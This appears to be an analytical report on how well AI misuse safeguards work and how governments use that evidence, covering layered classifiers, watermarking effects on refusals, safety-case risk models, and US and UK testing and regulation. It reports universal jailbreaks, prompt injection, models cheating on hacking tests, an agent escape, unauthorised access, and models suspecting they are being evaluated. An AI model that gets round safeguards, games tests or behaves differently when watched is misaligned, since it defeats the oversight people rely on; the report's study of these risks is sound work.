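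The layers stopped very different shares of the attacks that reached them. Refusal training let through about seven in eight of the prompts that would otherwise have worked, although it stops nearly everyone who simply asks for something harmful. The request classifier missed about one in seven of the remaining attacks, and the answer classifier missed about one in four of those still left. To tell whether the layers failed independently, we would also need to know how often the answer classifier misses attacks when it works alone.

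Layers that use different information seem to fail together less often. In Anthropic's newer system, for example, the probe that reads activations and the classifier that reads text tend to make different mistakes. But AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested. Such a jailbreak has to get past every layer reliably.

Layers can also fail together without being attacked. In Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents, classifiers and monitoring were already off when the network turned out to be open, and a monitor that later read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning repeated the model's mistake. But in OpenAI's September escape, the monitoring still worked after two other layers failed.

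### When a watermark changes what a model refuses

Safeguards can also interfere with one another. A text watermark affects which words a model chooses, and the first few words of an answer largely determine whether it is a refusal.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested the green-list watermark and Aaronson's keyed-number method on seven open models with 1.5 to 27 billion weights. Both methods made models less truthful on a standard test, and the green list had the larger effect. The effect on refusals varied between models, with two changing in opposite directions.

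| Model and watermark | Change in refusals of harmless requests | Change in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, green list | +14.2% | fewer |
| Phi-3-Mini, Aaronson's method | +43.5% | fewer |
| Qwen2-7B, green list | −7.0% | +1.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, Aaronson's method | −9.1% | +3.9% |

Watermarking mostly made Phi-3-Mini more cautious about everything, so a test that counted only unsafe answers would have made the change look like an improvement. It made Llama 3.1 and Mistral give more unsafe answers but barely changed how often they refused harmless requests. Bigger models were not safer overall. In one family, the larger models were less sensitive to green-list watermarking but more sensitive to Aaronson's method.

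Aaronson's method had an effect even though it leaves a model's probabilities unchanged on average over all possible keys. Verma and colleagues argue that the method restricts the randomness in each answer and so changes the sequence of words the model produces.

Using a single key may also matter. Chat software usually puts the same formatting marks just before every answer, so the keyed numbers for the first word can be the same for every request. Suppose a model opens with "I", as in "I can't help", 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time. If the key gives "I" the number 0.5 and "Sure" the number 0.95, their values of u^(1/p) are about 0.46 and 0.60, so "Sure" is chosen every time. Most other keys would lead to the refusal, and "Sure" would still be chosen 10% of the time on average over all keys, but a company that uses one key doesn't get that average.

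The researchers' remedy, Alignment Resampling, generates several watermarked answers and uses a separate reward model to pick the best. Two to four answers were enough to restore most of the lost truthfulness, safety and helpfulness, without making the watermark harder to detect. Each additional answer helps less. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two answers scores on average 0.56 standard deviations higher than a single answer, the best of four 1.03 higher and the best of sixteen 1.77 higher.

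Resampling with four candidates takes about four times as much computing power as writing one answer, and the result depends on the reward model's scores. It also requires modifying Aaronson's method, which would otherwise produce the same answer each time, and the modified version no longer guarantees that the probabilities stay the same.

The press article *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026), published in September, appears to be based on *The Provenance Tax*, a blog post Lasso Security published the day before. Lasso tested six models with SynthID-Text, the method on which Claude's watermark is based. It found that watermarking changed which tools agents used and weakened refusals under prompt injection, and that the size of these effects depended on the model and the watermarking key. On some models, the watermark changed behaviour more than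 a change in temperature did.

Lasso Security compared each watermarked run with an unwatermarked one because the overall refusal rate can miss changes in individual responses. If ten requests in 100 switch from refusal to compliance and ten switch the other way, the rate stays the same even though 20 responses have changed. Blanco (2026) reports in *Watermarking IA* that the share of such changes rose from 6% to 23.5% under prompt injection for one model, Gemma 3 27B. Compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points. These figures are second-hand, and Blanco counts seven models where Lasso counts six. Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in the result.

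*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) had a more reassuring result on writing quality. It compared answers to 500 open-ended questions from two models, with and without SynthID-Text, and found that the watermark changed the prose no more than a different set of random numbers did. But the comparison left out any question a model refused, so it doesn't test safety.

All these experiments used open models much smaller than Claude, without the classifiers used in a hosted product. They don't show that Claude's watermark weakens its refusals, but they are a good reason to test refusals with the watermark on and with the same key the company will use in deployment.

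### From red-team effort to expected harm

A developer may know that skilled testers needed 30 hours to beat its safeguards, but that figure alone can't settle whether the model is safe to release. In February 2025 AISI proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, which set out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and whom they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards.
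3. Gather evidence of how well they work.
4. Plan how to keep checking them after release.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The last step can be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AISI, wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They assume the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

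Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Paid testers then try to get answers by any method they like, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they got answered and how long they spent evading the safeguards.

Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

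The developer combines the curves with estimates of how attackers behave. The added risk from releasing the assistant is:

U = aD ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time t is p₁(t) with the protected assistant and p₀(t) without any assistant. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

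To find p₁, the developer estimates how quickly attackers would progress with an unprotected assistant, then adds the time they would lose to the safeguards. Suppose every attacker gives up after 60 days and would send an unprotected assistant ten requests a day. Testing suggests that getting 300 requests past the safeguards takes an extra 30 days, including the time lost to bans. An attacker therefore needs 60 days to get 300 answers instead of 30, so the chance of success after 60 days with safeguards is the same as after 30 days without them.

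The table completes the example with invented figures: 100 attempts a year, £10 million of damage per success, and a 2% chance of success after 30 days with an unprotected assistant.

| Situation | Chance of success in 60 days | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 1 | £10 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 5 | £50 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 2 | £20 million |

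The safeguards cut the added damage from £40 million a year to £10 million. If the developer had set a limit of £5 million, it would need stronger safeguards before release.

The developer must also keep testing after release, because far more people will be looking for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to use the answers. A one-month response would be much too slow for an attack that takes only days.

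### The weakest assumptions

The figures for attackers are the least certain. Nobody knows how many people will attempt a given attack each year or how long they will persist, so the model relies on surveys of experts. The estimated damage rises in proportion to the number of attempts. If there were 1,000 attempts a year in the example instead of 100, the added damage would be £100 million. The researchers describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

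In the model, the number of attempts is also fixed, and the assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. But an assistant that makes an attack seem easier may encourage more people to try. A published jailbreak could do the same, and could also cut the time needed to evade the safeguards to minutes for everyone who copies it. In the example, the added damage would then return to nearly £40 million. The researchers try to allow for copying by letting testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks, but this can't account for jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

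Another assumption is that the safeguards tested are also in place after release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where they were not. For about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Even an excellent test of those classifiers would not have measured the risk from conversations they didn't screen.

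The safety case also covers only novices and one route to harm, so it doesn't rule out misuse by a skilled group. It works best when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks. If one answer is enough to do serious damage, a safeguard offers little protection even if it takes a long time to beat.

Despite these weaknesses, writing down the assumptions is useful because others can challenge each one. A developer can also choose cautious figures, though very cautious ones may lead it to withhold a model that would have done little harm.

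### What tests miss

A test with no failures doesn't prove that failures never happen. If 10,000 independent runs are all clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day. Anthropic first counted unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 10,000 independent runs would have about a 65% chance of finding no cases.

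Rare failures are also hard to find in records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company at first overlooked the fourth incident because it relied on a quick search by an AI agent.

Real attackers can spend much more time than testers. If 10,000 people each spent an hour attacking a released model, they would put in nearly six times as many hours as Anthropic's testers spent attacking its newer classifiers. Attackers can also use more computing power, and AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable agents appeared to be.

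A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it, and it may behave well whatever it believes. But testers would normally check whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour by comparing cases where it suspected one with cases where it didn't, and here only 4% of cases are left for the second group.

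Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That argument is weaker now that a model so often considers whether it is being tested. They also argued that a model with goals of its own would probably have no reason to help a novice build a weapon. Test awareness is therefore a bigger problem for evidence about loss of control than for evidence about misuse.

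The opposite mistake can also be dangerous, as when Claude models took real companies for part of a simulation.

### Low risk, but for which reason?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that safeguards will prevent the harm.

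Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines the two to assess whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic rates this risk as low, up from very low in February. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. A model is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended.

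Anthropic also expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most cases, but it considers this only "somewhat likely" in the worst case, where a model has severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment. The company acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that test awareness may be more common than it thinks.

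In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

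The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

Those who agree that the risk is low therefore still disagree about how long it will stay low. If safeguards keep the risk low, a company can strengthen them as its models improve, but an argument based on limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also relied partly on limited capability when it agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

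That capability is hard to measure, since AISI found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public data. It assessed the risk from AI systems that speed up AI research and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

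### Evidence from outside tests

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. This is evidence that people try to misuse AI models and that companies block some of those attempts. It doesn't show that any of these people could have built a weapon with Claude's help, or that they failed to get the same help elsewhere.

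Bengio and colleagues reported that offenders rely on modified open-weight image generators to make child sexual abuse material. This suggests that safeguards on hosted generators deter offenders from using them, though privacy may also matter to offenders. It also suggests that many offenders switch tools, in which case the safeguards protect the hosted service more than they protect children.

The evidence for containment is more direct, because investigators can follow what happened after a safeguard worked. In AISI's July incident, virtual machines protected the institute's other systems. Such cases show that safeguards can limit damage, but there are too few to estimate how often they do, and nobody knows exactly what the agents would have done next if the safeguards had failed.

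Watermarks have the least evidence of this kind. Experiments show that labels change how people judge a headline, but they don't measure how many frauds or false rumours watermarking has prevented.

Tracking what users do after a safeguard blocks them would give better evidence. A company could count how many try again, how many succeed and how many leave. Several companies could also check whether the same people turn up on another service, but they couldn't track anyone who downloaded an open-weight model.

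## How do governments use this evidence?

Few ministers read jailbreak studies. Most learn about safeguards from expert reviews, government testers and the press, and these accounts can omit important conditions on a study's results.

### The International AI Safety Report

Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl). Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full control over the content. Staff from AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat for the November 2025 update.

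The experts make no policy recommendations. They can report that attackers still get past a safeguard, but they can't recommend that a government block the product. This probably helps countries with very different AI policies accept the same findings, but each government still has to decide how much risk to tolerate.

In the November update, which covers technical safeguards, Bengio and colleagues judged that every current technique has flaws and that combining safeguards in layers can protect much better than using any one alone. They found that techniques for protecting open-weight models were still immature, and that fairly simple processing can remove or forge watermarks. They were uncertain how well safeguards protect against growing harms, partly because researchers have few shared ways to measure this.

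The second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before an international AI summit in India. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it reached a similar conclusion: safeguards are improving, but attackers can still get around them, and open-weight models are particularly exposed. BISI's summary of the edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

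The update expresses uncertainty in phrases such as "some evidence suggests" and "too early to assess" but doesn't define them numerically, so a minister can't tell how strong "some evidence" is without looking at the studies behind it. In reports by the UN's climate panel, by contrast, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that some evidence suggests safeguards are taking less effort to defeat, relative to the effort of building them. Their main evidence was a study in which 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to cause unwanted behaviour. A month later, AISI reported that experts were taking much longer to find jailbreaks for some models. Both findings can be true because they concern different attacks, but a minister who read only one could easily misjudge how well safeguards work.

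The update marks with an asterisk each source published by an AI company or written mostly by company researchers. The label matters for the update's best-known figure, that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time, because the success rates came from developers.

### What government testers can see

Outside researchers usually test a finished product and can't tell which safeguard blocked a request. Government testers often get more access. Anthropic has given AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, prototypes of new safeguards and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers can therefore compare the answer a jailbreak gets from a protected model with the answer an unprotected model gives, and find weaknesses before release.

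CAISI has similar arrangements with other companies. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers may give it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

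When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets past a system's safeguards, it tells the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The public learns much less than the companies do. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI combined results from more than 30 systems, withheld details of its most dangerous tests and chose not to compare named companies. The Star reported that when AISI's testers got one system to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home, The New York Times agreed not to name the system.

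Secrecy gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but it can leave a business choosing between two models unaware of which one AISI broke more easily. AISI has been more specific in some recent work, such as an October 2026 analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

Government testers depend on companies for access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although it gave access to similar US organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. AISI later tested a pre-release version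 of Mythos 5.2, so a company can evidently decide whether to give access model by model.

The British government uses the findings to inform policy, advise AI companies and work with its security agencies, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Britain has no general law requiring a model to pass AISI's tests, so the findings improve safeguards mainly when a company chooses to act on them.

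### How "40-fold" changed its meaning

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, and the UK government issued a press release the same day, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The same figure appeared in both documents and in news coverage by UKTN (2025) and MLex (*AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*, 2025).

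| Publication | What took about 40 times as long | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's technical report | Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later of two models, released six months apart | |
| Press release | Finding a universal jailbreak, "between model generations" | No mention of biology or of only two models |
| UKTN | Finding a universal jailbreak, compared with "previous tests" | The figure seems to describe AISI's tests in general |
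| MLex | Breaking into models, compared with two years ago | Six months has become two years |

The press release also called the change a "40-fold improvement". This could suggest that safeguards had become 40 times as good, although the jailbreak used on the later model still got answers to 89% of harmful requests. The press release did state that every system remained vulnerable.

AISI doesn't identify who made the two models, though "model generations" suggests successive models from one company. In another test, AISI found a roughly tenfold difference between two companies' models, so some of the 40-fold difference might come from differences between developers rather than progress over time. The subject matters too, since Davies reported that one model was far harder to break on biology than on other harmful subjects.

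A minister who read only the press release might conclude that safeguards were improving fast enough for the government to delay rules, but the technical report gives reason to ask about hacking, fraud and the companies that AISI didn't name.

Expert reviews can also leave out a finding's conditions when they summarize it. The body of the November update reports that attackers using prompt injection succeed about half the time within ten tries. The summary at the front says that attackers can "bypass safeguards" at that rate, which a reader could take to include jailbreaking a model to get help with weapons.

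### What the rules ask of safeguards

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce severe, large-scale risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, which is separate from the code on marking AI content.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires companies to provide evidence about their safeguards, which must withstand attacks, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. The company must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the safeguards and their limits, justifies the remaining risk, and states what could make that justification fail. The company must usually also involve independent evaluators.

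But the Code doesn't set a standard that safeguards must meet, such as a maximum attack success rate. Each company defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge its reasoning. Most of the evidence goes to the regulator rather than the public. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act only in August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outsiders to check whether those safeguards work. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report certain serious incidents to the state.

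The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a company breaks its own framework, but it doesn't set a minimum strength for safeguards. A company that promises to test its classifiers before each release, and does so, has kept its promise even if an expert can break them in ten minutes.

Companies' own safety frameworks vary even more. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 by November 2025. These typically list dangerous abilities and the protections a company will add if a model gains them, but often don't explain how an ability would lead to real harm. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found that companies were vague about the extra security they would give their higher-risk models. OpenAI has since gone further by requiring safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use or release.

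| Rule | Legal force | Does it demand evidence that safeguards work? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Yes, but with no fixed pass mark |
| California's law | Binding | Partly: companies must describe their methods and summarise their assessments |
| Company frameworks | Mostly voluntary, unless a law requires the company to follow them | It depends on the company |

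Even thorough documentation may not show whether a safeguard prevents harm. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their practices under a G7 scheme. Few had systematically checked the controls they described against real-world outcomes. Another study found that companies had kept their voluntary promises best on marking AI content and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

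### What the June order rested on

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order specified that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The trigger was the jailbreak that Amazon researchers reported. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials and then spoke to the treasury secretary. He also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

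The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. When it didn't, the Commerce Department imposed the ban on foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

The public evidence is limited. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the official letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained in more detail that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The first statement had not mentioned that code.

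A successful bypass shows that a safeguard can fail. To judge the danger, officials also needed to know how much more the model could help an attacker than other available tools could. Anthropic tested this and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but the government has published no competing measurement.

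The government's best argument is that Anthropic itself had called the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards, so even a small gap in them might lead to a larger one. Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. One told Fox Business that the company had been reckless (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), and a source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

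Mistrust may also have contributed to the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that officials were unhappy that Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. The order therefore can't be treated as just a judgement on the strength of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

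Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, it began work on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
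- how easily other people could find it.

Such a scale might have clarified the June dispute without settling it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria, but it was relatively simple, so it might score higher on the other two. The proposal didn't specify how to weight the criteria, so the government and Anthropic could still have disagreed about that.

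### Approval without a published standard

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse, and that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June.

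The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but didn't publish it. It was still secret in October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who had access to it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore don't know whether developers must show that their safeguards resist attack, or how resistant the safeguards must be. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "almost vibes-based system".

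Its legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, which the June executive order doesn't cite. The export controls rest on separate powers, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Congress didn't design those powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

Congress is considering three major bills that would strengthen federal oversight of AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

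| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

Evaluators inside companies would depend less on invitations than AISI and CAISI do now. They could check whether safeguards are switched on during internal tests, which was a problem in the July incidents. Requiring approval would give the government more power, but officials would still have to decide what evidence is good enough. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

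### Acting on incomplete evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, they can act early on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late.

Early rules can also lock in weak safeguards. If a law had required circuit breakers when they appeared in 2024, companies would have had to keep using a defence that other researchers broke about a month later. Requiring a minimum score on a fixed list of attacks could cause a similar problem, because companies could train their models to resist those particular attacks.

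Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, opposes restricting models for a different reason. He told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care about export rules and that governments should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack. Better defences would help whichever model an attacker used, but they take time to build, and strong safeguards can provide some of that time.

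Waiting is also risky because companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to disclose. OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face attack left out earlier warnings, and Anthropic initially missed one of its four incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have not been enough, and wants companies to report serious incidents to a government that can investigate them.

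A rule requiring companies to report break-ins or give testers access is easier to justify on incomplete evidence than one requiring a particular safeguard, because the government doesn't need to know which classifier works best. Both measures would produce better evidence for later rules. But they would do little to stop an attack already under way, so some governments will also want the power to block a release.

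Many critics of the June order accept in principle that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic wants a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also supports this power but calls the system that emerged in June arbitrary. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions if the government had to disclose them and courts could review them.

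The amount of evidence needed should also depend on whether a mistake can be corrected. Wrongly suspending a hosted model harms its users, as happened with Fable 5, but the government can reverse the suspension within weeks. Releasing a model's weights is permanent, so the case for acting on limited evidence is strongest before the release of an open-weight model with a new dangerous ability. In June the government acted against a hosted model, which its developer could still have patched or withdrawn later.
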